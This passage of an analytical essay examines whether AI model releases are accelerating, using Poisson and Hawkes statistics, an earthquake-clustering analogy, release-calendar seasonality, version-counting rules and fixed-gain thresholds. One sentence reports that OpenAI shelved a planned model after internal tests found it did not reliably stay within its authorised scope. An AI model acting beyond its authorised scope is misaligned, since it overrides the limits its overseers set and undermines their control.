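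A few dozen releases are too few to show whether one release triggers another. In Segreto's tally for 2026, releases came every 8.6 days on average. At that rate, chance alone would produce about 27 pairs of releases within ten days of each other, with a standard deviation of about 5. At the same average rate, a branching ratio of 0.25 with an average delay of ten days would add about 5 pairs, too few to distinguish from chance. A ratio of 0.5 would add about 14, enough to notice (own calculations). But a few weeks in which every laboratory was busy for its own reasons could add as many.

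Allowing the background to vary doesn't solve the problem with so little data, because the result depends mainly on how quickly the analyst lets it change. If it can change every month, it absorbs most of the bunching and the ratio falls towards zero. If it can change only slowly, the same bunching counts as triggering. Internal records of planned and actual launch dates would be much better evidence than a longer list of releases.

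### A Hawkes model of AI patents

No published study appears to have fitted a Hawkes process to AI model releases. The closest is *Coupled-NeuralHP* (Rafe and Das, 2026), which studies patents. It uses an official dataset to identify those about AI among 7.1 million US patent documents published from 2014 to 2023, and counts them by month in eight fields, such as machine learning, vision and hardware. Its model combines a Hawkes process for the patents with an index of public interest based on Google searches.

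They tested the model on data from 2023, which they hadn't used to fit it. Its typical error was 471 documents, compared with 532 for a plain self-exciting Hawkes process. Its score for predicting the counts was also better, at −30.4 against −34.7, but the 95% intervals overlap widely. Public interest didn't account for the gain, since a version without a link between searches and patents did equally well.

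The study compares forecasts, and the configuration that performed best gave no weight to a separate self-exciting component, so it doesn't establish that AI patents trigger each other. Monthly counts also hide any triggering that takes only days or weeks.

Rafe and Das also looked for sudden changes around four events of 2022, including the releases of Stable Diffusion and ChatGPT. For each candidate month, they checked how much the fit improved if the model could change at that point. Of the 12 months, February improved the fit most, although they had included it as a placebo because nothing notable happened then. The month of ChatGPT's release ranked 11th. This is weak evidence about research because the US patent office normally publishes applications 18 months after filing, so most applications that ChatGPT inspired would have appeared after the data ended.

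### The earthquakes after 2004

Seismologists have already studied a similar question with better data. Earthquakes of magnitude 9.0 off Sumatra in December 2004, 8.8 in Chile in 2010 and 9.0 in Japan in March 2011 led some researchers to suspect that great earthquakes had become more frequent worldwide. *Global risk of big earthquakes has not recently increased* (Shearer and Stark, 2012) tested this on earthquakes of magnitude 7 or more from 1900 to August 2011.

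Large earthquakes trigger aftershocks, so Shearer and Stark first removed every earthquake that followed a larger one within three years and 1,000 kilometres. They chose a strict rule because they were testing whether distant earthquakes are related. It removes even two later Sumatran earthquakes of magnitudes 8.6 and 8.5.

They then ran three tests of a constant-rate Poisson process. The first, a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, checks whether the dates are spread evenly over the period. The second divides the period into 100 equal windows and checks whether the counts vary too much for such a process. The third checks whether the numbers of windows with no earthquakes, one earthquake and so on match the Poisson formula. Clarke made a similar comparison for flying bombs.

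| Minimum magnitude | Aftershocks | Earthquakes | p, even spread | p, variance of counts | p, Poisson formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7.0 | Included | 1,756 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.086 |
| 7.0 | Removed | 759 | 0.075 | 0.766 | 0.714 |
| 7.5 | Included | 444 | 0.229 | 0.241 | 0.620 |
| 7.5 | Removed | 330 | 0.940 | 0.888 | 0.100 |
| 8.0 | Included | 82 | 0.338 | 0.791 | 0.257 |
| 8.0 | Removed | 75 | 0.603 | 0.894 | 0.223 |

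Two tests firmly reject a constant earthquake rate for the largest catalogue when aftershocks are included, but no test rejects it at any magnitude once they are removed. Andrew Michael independently reached the same conclusion in *Random variability explains apparent global clustering of large earthquakes* (2011).

People noticed the recent cluster before anyone tested it. Of the 75 earthquakes of magnitude 8 or more, nine fell in the 2,269 days between December 2004 and March 2011, compared with about four expected at a constant rate. If someone had chosen that period in advance, the chance of nine or more would have been about 2% (own calculation). But a similar cluster in any other period would also have attracted attention. Shearer and Stark simulated 100,000 random catalogues, and about 85% had at least nine such earthquakes within some period of that length.

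They also simulated an analyst who tries different magnitude thresholds and cluster sizes to find the least likely concentration of events in a catalogue. In 74% of 1,000 random catalogues, the analyst found a cluster with a nominal p-value below 5%, and in 30% found one below 1%. A commentator who can choose which companies to follow, which models to count and when to start has at least as much freedom.

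The most unusual feature was the absence of any earthquake of magnitude 8.5 or more for nearly 40 years before December 2004. A gap that long has a probability of only about 1.3% if the rate is constant. Shearer and Stark gave this little weight too, because they had picked out the gap after seeing the data.

Only 16 earthquakes reached magnitude 8.5, so a moderate change in the rate could have gone undetected, and Shearer and Stark accept that real changes may have contributed to the pattern. Their conclusion also relies on physics, because the rate of smaller earthquakes was close to normal and they knew of no plausible mechanism that would affect only the largest ones. The same argument does not work for AI releases, because better tools, larger budgets and stronger rivalry could all plausibly raise the rate.

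Seismologists face the same classification problem as people who count flagship models. If newer methods gave every earthquake a magnitude 0.1 units higher, the apparent rate of earthquakes above a fixed magnitude would rise by 25% to 35%.

Analysts can't safely remove triggered AI releases from the data the way seismologists remove aftershocks. Seismologists can use distance to decide which earthquakes might be related, but distance doesn't help with AI releases because every major laboratory can see every launch. Suppose an analyst keeps only releases that follow at least seven days without another. If releases are independent, this rule keeps 83% of them at Segreto's 2023 rate but only 44% at his 2026 rate, because gaps are shorter when releases are more frequent. A real fourfold rise would then look like a rise of about 2.3 times (own calculations).

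## Release calendars, version names and withheld models

A laboratory can change its release count without changing its research or reacting to a rival. It may delay a launch until a conference, release one update under several names, or withhold a finished model.

### Busy and quiet seasons

OpenAI updated GPT-6 Sol to version 6.1 at DevDay, its annual developer conference, according to Webtekno's *OpenAI, GPT-6.2 Astra ve GPT-6.2 Sol Modellerini ChatGPT ve Codex’e Getirdi*. Launches also cluster before the end of the year and become less frequent over the winter holidays. The website endoflife.date, which tracks how long companies support their software, lists new OpenAI models on 11, 16 and 18 December 2025. The company's next text model came 49 days after the last of these. A year earlier, 57 days passed between the releases of o1 in early December and o3-mini at the end of January.

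This makes comparisons between part of a year and a full year unreliable. The table counts the days up to 26 November 2026 on which OpenAI launched at least one model of any kind, including image and audio models, according to endoflife.date's list (own calculations).

| Period in 2026 | Compared with | Launch days, 2025 | Launch days, 2026 | Change in rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January to June | All of 2025 | 21 in 365 days | 10 in 181 days | −4% |
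| January to June | The same months | 8 in 181 days | 10 in 181 days | +25% |
| 1 July to 26 November | All of 2025 | 21 in 365 days | 14 in 149 days | +63% |
| 1 July to 26 November | The same dates | 10 in 149 days | 14 in 149 days | +40% |

The first half of 2026 looks flat compared with the whole of 2025 because the full year includes a busy autumn. For the same reason, comparing with the full year exaggerates the rise since July. Over the same dates in each year, there were 18 launch days in 2025 and 24 in 2026, a rise of 33%. If the rate had not changed, a split at least this uneven in favour of 2026 would occur 22% of the time (own calculation).

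If other laboratories follow a similar calendar, Segreto's comparison of January to mid-July 2026 with all of 2025 understates the rise in flagship releases. But LM Market Cap's doubling from August is probably partly seasonal.

Comparing the same months in different years doesn't correct for an event that moves between months. OpenAI held DevDay on 6 October in 2025 and on 29 September in 2026, so it fell in the fourth quarter of 2025 but the third quarter of 2026. An analyst can check whether this affects the result by moving the quarter boundary a week in either direction.

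With several years of data, it is better to estimate the season and the trend together. The Poisson regression used earlier for yearly counts needs one more term:

$$\ln\mu_i = \ln L_i + \alpha + \beta m_i + \gamma_{q(i)},$$

where $\gamma_{q(i)}$ is an adjustment for the quarter in which period $i$ falls, with the first quarter's adjustment set to zero. The growth rate $\beta$ then reflects only differences between the same quarters of different years. For OpenAI's launch days in 2025 and 2026, the model gives growth of 31% a year, with a 95% interval from a fall of 27% to a rise of 137% (own calculation). Two years from one company are clearly too little. LM Market Cap's monthly table covers only about one year, so no model can separate its busy autumn from a lasting change.

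Chance can also produce an apparent seasonal pattern. None of the 17 records on Epoch's capability index between GPT-4 and September 2026 fell in January, but 17 random dates would all fall outside the three Januaries in that period about 27% of the time (own calculation).

### One model family, four counts

OpenAI launched GPT-5 on 7 August 2025 and its successor, GPT-6 Astra, on 3 September 2026. In between, it released six point updates, from GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.6, most of them in several versions. The table counts the text models with GPT-5 in their name on endoflife.date's list. The last two columns split the 392 days between the two launches in half and leave out the GPT-5 launch itself (own counts).

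| Counting rule | Total | First half | Second half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every named model | 27 | 11 | 11 |
| One event per launch day | 14 | 7 | 6 |
| One event per point version | 7 | 3 | 3 |
| Major versions only | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The total ranges from 1 to 27 depending on the counting rule, but no rule gives a rising rate within the family. A bad counting rule distorts the results most when a company changes how it names its models during the period.

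A change in how OpenAI names its models exaggerates the rise in its release rate after GPT-5. The list has only eight text models with GPT-4 in the name from the 877 days between the launches of GPT-4 and GPT-5. Going by names alone, the release rate then rose 7.6 times. But GPT-5 replaced several reasoning models as well as GPT-4o, as 9to5Mac notes, and OpenAI had sold the reasoning models under names such as o1 and o3. Counting the nine o-series models reduces the increase to 3.6 times, and counting launch days instead of names reduces it to 2.6 (own calculations). Even 2.6 is probably too high, because the list leaves out previews and so omits GPT-4.5, which OpenAI offered developers only as a preview.

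Counting only major versions removes almost all of this inflation, but it also removes almost all of the data. GPT-5 came 877 days after GPT-4, and GPT-6 came 392 days after GPT-5, so the first gap was about 2.2 times as long as the second. If gaps are exponentially distributed with a constant mean, the first of two gaps will be at least that many times as long as the second 31% of the time (own calculation).

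Cowen's example of the two Codex releases also looks different when every Codex model is listed. GPT-5-Codex came out in September 2025, and the next four Codex models followed at gaps of 59, 6, 29 and 49 days. The 49-day gap, which prompted Cowen to write, was longer than the two before it. OpenAI has released no further model with Codex in its name, but GPT-5.4 came out 28 days after GPT-5.3-Codex. If GPT-5.4 counts as the next Codex, Cowen's guess of a one-month gap was about right, though the next two point versions took 49 and 77 days.

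### Snapshots, previews and settings

Epoch AI often has many test results for one model, so its index needs a counting rule. Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks* explains that it combines results from different settings, such as reasoning effort, and keeps the highest score on each benchmark. It merges entries only if they have the same name and release date. GPT-5 at medium and high effort therefore counts as one model, while GPT-5 mini and versions of GPT-4o from different dates count separately.

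The rule removes a lot of duplication. An edition of Epoch AI's table from summer 2026 has at least five rows for Claude Opus 4.6, each with a different thinking setting but the same index score. But the rule doesn't correct for companies releasing more sizes of the same model. Epoch AI also sometimes departs from it. For example, the table has a single entry for both the 5 June 2025 preview of Gemini 2.5 Pro and the general release on 17 June.

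A model's recorded release date can differ by months depending on whether a source counts its preview. GPT-4 Turbo is dated 6 November 2023 on endoflife.date, when OpenAI introduced a preview, but 9 April 2024 in Epoch AI's record list. The two sources also give different dates for GPT-5 Pro, with August 2025 on endoflife.date and October 2025 in Epoch AI's list. Mixing dates from the two lists could create or remove an apparent burst of releases.

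Some names don't refer to a new model. OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026) lists three model names on 7 August 2026. One is GPT-5.6 Cyber, and the other two are access tiers for approved security researchers. The lower tier gives access to models such as GPT-5.6 Sol, which had been out for a month. A program that counts new names in the log would count all three as releases.

Naming can also reduce the number of models counted. GPT-5 Pro was a separate model on endoflife.date's list, but its recommended replacement is GPT-6.1 Sol with a setting switched to "pro". The model behind some names can even change without a release. Iacono (2026), in *The Half-Lives of Generative-AI Evidence*, notes that Anthropic could route some requests for Claude Fable 5 to Opus 4.8 when they triggered its safeguards. Only seven of the 40 studies of AI models he audited gave a dated version or something equally precise,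 so this ambiguity is common in research too.

Researchers can best avoid choosing a convenient rule by writing it down before the next releases. Thomas and colleagues did this for their experiments on future models. They registered four companies, required mid-tier conversational models, and excluded "mini", "lite" and special-purpose versions. They advise making such criteria precise enough for an outsider to apply and planning for entirely new model families.

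Name changes make it hard to exclude small models consistently. With GPT-5.6, OpenAI replaced its size labels with Sol, Terra and Luna. The site endoflife.date lists GPT-6.1 Terra as the recommended replacement for GPT-5 mini and GPT-6 Luna as the one for GPT-5 nano. A rule from 2025 that excluded names containing "mini" or "nano" would count both replacements and produce a false rise in releases. A limit based on price or benchmark score would be more reliable.

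### Smaller updates at the same pace of progress

If capability rises by $v$ points a year and each update adds $g$ points, the number of updates per year is

$$r = \frac{v}{g}.$$

Halving $g$ therefore doubles $r$ while $v$ stays the same. The frontier of Epoch's index has risen about 14 points a year since September 2024, which gives these figures (own calculations).

| Gain per update | Updates a year | Gap between updates |
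|---|---|---|
| 7 points | 2 | 183 days |
| 3.5 points | 4 | 91 days |
| 1.75 points | 8 | 46 days |
| 0.875 points | 16 | 23 days |

A trend test on the release dates would eventually detect each doubling, although progress had not changed.

Claude Opus is an example of how faster improvement and smaller updates can occur together. Anthropic made two updates in the 186 days from Opus 4 to Opus 4.5 and three in the 185 days from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.8, so the release rate rose by half. The gain on the summer edition of Epoch's index rose by a third, from 6.5 to 8.7 points, while the average gain per update fell from 3.3 to 2.9 points (own calculations). If the scores are right, faster improvement matched most of the rise in the release rate. But this is uncertain, because the 90% interval for a single model is about ten points wide.

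Gains from individual updates vary far more than the averages. Opus 4.6 gained 5.9 points on its predecessor and Opus 4.7 only 0.8. GPT-5.1 scored slightly lower than GPT-5 but still counts as a release. According to 9to5Mac, OpenAI promised that it would give warmer and more natural answers, which a capability index isn't meant to measure.

### Finished models that stay inside the company

Safety testing, legal review and waiting may delay a model's public release. If every model were delayed equally, the gaps between release dates wouldn't change. Delays distort the measured rate only when they get longer or shorter.

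Let $\lambda$ be the rate at which a company finishes models and $D(t)$ the delay for a model finished at time $t$. Provided the models come out in the order in which the company finished them, the public release rate is

$$\lambda_{\text{public}} = \frac{\lambda}{1 + D'(t)},$$

where $D'(t)$ is the rate at which the delay grows. If the delay grows from one month to four over a year, $D'$ is 0.25 and the public rate is 20% below the true one. If it shrinks from four months to one, the public rate is 33% too high (own calculations). A company that cuts its testing time would therefore seem to speed up until there was nothing left to cut.

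Epoch AI's table gives OpenAI's o3 a publication date of 20 December 2024 and a release date of 16 April 2025, an unusually long gap of 117 days. With the earlier date, o3 would have taken the record three days after o1, and Gemini 2.5 Pro would never have held it. The Laplace statistic for records since GPT-4 would fall from 1.76 to 1.65 (own calculation), so that result doesn't depend much on this date. OpenAI may have changed the model between the two dates.

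Companies also withhold models for safety reasons. Anthropic published the system card for Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 but gave only selected organisations access to the model. Nine days later it released Claude Opus 4.7 to the public, and Claude Fable 5 followed on 9 June. The gap after Opus 4.6, Anthropic's previous top model, is 61 days if Mythos Preview counts as a release and 124 days if the gap is measured to Fable 5, which took the lead on Epoch's index (own calculations).

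A release can also be reversed. Iacono notes that Anthropic had to restore access to Fable 5 on 1 July. The model's time at the top of a record list therefore includes days when customers couldn't use it.

OpenAI's training pauses are hard to see in its release dates. In *Path to Astra* (2026), the company reported that in August it paused the reinforcement learning that prepares models for deployment for two weeks. It also held back its largest planned run until 28 August. When GPT-6 Astra came out on 3 September, Engadget's *OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra is 'the most intelligent and aligned model'* suggested that it might be OpenAI's last major model for a while. The Associated Press reported a further pause in late September.

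OpenAI launched new GPT-6 text models on five more days by 26 November. These launch days came 1.8 times as often as those in the GPT-5 period, although an increase this large would arise by chance about 20% of the time (own calculations). Most launches were of smaller or specialised models, including GPT-6 Cyber, which OpenAI released on 5 November for security work.

Releases in the most capable tier did slow down. Reuters (2026) reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* that OpenAI had dropped the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because it didn't reliably stay within its authorised scope. The next public Astra was GPT-6.2, released on 17 November, 75 days after the first. If GPT-6.1 Astra had come out in mid-October, there would have been two gaps of five or six weeks instead of one of almost eleven.

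InfoCity's *OpenAI представила флагманские модели GPT-6.2 Astra и Sol* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 5.2% higher than GPT-6 Astra on Agents' Last Exam, a test of long tasks, at less than a third of the cost. GPT-6.2 Astra is also the first public OpenAI model that the company rates "High" for AI self-improvement, the ability to speed up the development of new AI. Capability therefore grew during the longer gap. GPT-6.1 Astra has no public scores, so it is unknown how much of the improvement OpenAI already had in September.

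OpenAI released GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6.1 Terra but no GPT-6.1 Astra, which outsiders could have taken as a sign that it had withheld a model. On its own, a missing version number would be weak evidence, since Anthropic went from Opus 4.1 to Opus 4.5 and nothing suggests that it withheld three models in between.

Pauses don't explain every long gap between releases either. On the day GPT-6 Astra launched, Constellation Research's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra* (2026) said that OpenAI had fallen behind the pace of its rivals. OpenAI's longest wait between point versions in 2026, the 77 days from GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6, ended before the August pause began.

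Even a launch day can be ambiguous. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in stages (Ruberry, 2026, *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model*), starting with customers in its security programme. A few days make no difference to a yearly count, but they could change the order of launches in a busy week. The date a model first became available inside the company would best correct for all these delays, but laboratories rarely publish it.

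### Counting gains instead of releases

An analyst can avoid most naming problems by counting only gains of a fixed size. Tunguz did this with the Artificial Analysis index from November 2025 to August 2026. The median gap between gains of at least three points was about 3.5 months. At about 20 releases a month, that is about 70 releases for every gain of that size (own calculation). Nine and a half months is only long enough for about three such gaps, which is too few to show whether the pace is changing.

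His method also misses progress made in small steps. It counts a step only if a single model beats the previous best by at least three points. If laboratories released two two-point updates instead of each four-point one, the count would fall to zero even if progress continued at the same pace.

Counting the dates on which the frontier passes fixed levels avoids this problem. Epoch's index suits this method because its scale is linear, which according to Epoch AI means that a ten-point rise should in theory be equally impressive anywhere on it. The table uses levels five points apart and the scores from September 2026 (own calculations).

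| Level | First model to reach it | Date | Days since the previous level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 130 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 20 June 2024 | – |
| 135 | o1-mini | 12 September 2024 | 84 |
| 140 | o1 | 17 December 2024 | 96 |
| 145 | o3 | 16 April 2025 | 120 |
| 150 | GPT-5 | 7 August 2025 | 113 |
| 155 | GPT-5.2 Pro | 11 December 2025 | 126 |
| 160 | GPT-5.5 Pro | 23 April 2026 | 133 |

The gaps between five-point gains average 112 days and became slightly longer over time. By 1 September 2026, the frontier had gone 131 days without reaching 165. By 18 November, Claude Fable 5.2 had scored 174, passing both 165 and 170, so those two levels took an average of at most 105 days each, counting from April. Over the whole period, five-point gains came at a fairly steady pace while releases became more frequent.

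Revised scores still affect the dates. GPT-5.2 Pro passed 155 by only 0.07 points, and the summer edition lowered its score to 154.72. That made GPT-5.3-Codex the first model to reach 155 and moved the date 56 days later. Spacing the levels further apart would make such revisions less important but leave fewer events to test.

The opposite approach is to fix the length of time and measure the gain. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, propose this as a common test of whether AI is speeding up AI development. They want a warning threshold that several companies could share, because each company now defines its own. For a company's $n$th frontier model, with capability score $C_n$ and release date $t_n$, they define the rate of improvement over the last $k$ models as

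$$r_{n,k} = \frac{C_n - C_{n-k}}{t_n - t_{n-k}}.$$

Here a frontier model is one that beats all the company's earlier models. The company crosses the threshold if

$$\frac{r_{n,k}}{r_0} \ge 5 \quad \text{and} \quad t_n - t_{n-k} \ge 3 \text{ months},$$

where $r_0$ is the company's own rate in a fixed earlier period. The factor of five comes from OpenAI's safety framework, which describes a generation's worth of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024.

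A simpler version compares each model only with the one before it. It fails when releases are frequent, because consecutive models may never be three months apart, however fast they improve. Comparing each model with the one $k$ releases earlier solves this problem. If the rate of improvement isn't falling, the smallest $k$ that covers three months is enough. The number of updates within that period then doesn't affect the result.

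Anterola and colleagues apply the formula to Claude Mythos Preview. It scored 161 on Anthropic's own version of the index, which isn't directly comparable with Epoch's. Opus 4.6 was only 61 days older, so they go back to Opus 4.5, which scored 145 and came out 134 days before Mythos Preview. The rate is

$$r_{n,2} = \frac{161 - 145}{134} \times 365 \approx 43.6 \text{ points a year}.$$

Their baseline, from Claude 3 Opus to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, is 16.4 points a year, so the ratio is 2.7, well below five. Comparing with Opus 4.6 would give 3.3 but ignore the three-month rule. They warn that the scores, which they took from the system card PDF, are imprecise, but an error of two points in the gain would only move the ratio to between 2.3 and 3.0 (own calculation).

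The three-month minimum makes the measure less volatile, though a single strong model can still dominate it. The baseline also needs to stay fixed. If each new model updated it, a steady acceleration would raise the baseline too, and the ratio might never reach five. The formula doesn't identify the cause of an acceleration, so Anterola and colleagues suggest checking whether training or experimental computing power jumped at the same time.

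Dates of fixed gains are more useful for finding a trend across the industry, because they form a series of events that the usual tests can handle. The three-month rate gives an answer sooner for a single company that releases models often. Both still rely on dates that companies choose. If Anthropic had first revealed the same Mythos model on 9 June, the day it released Fable 5, Opus 4.6 would have been more than three months old and would have become the reference, making the ratio 1.6 instead of 2.7 (own calculation). Anterola and colleagues therefore prefer the date a model became available internally, and suggest outside audits in case companies delay releases to stay below the threshold.
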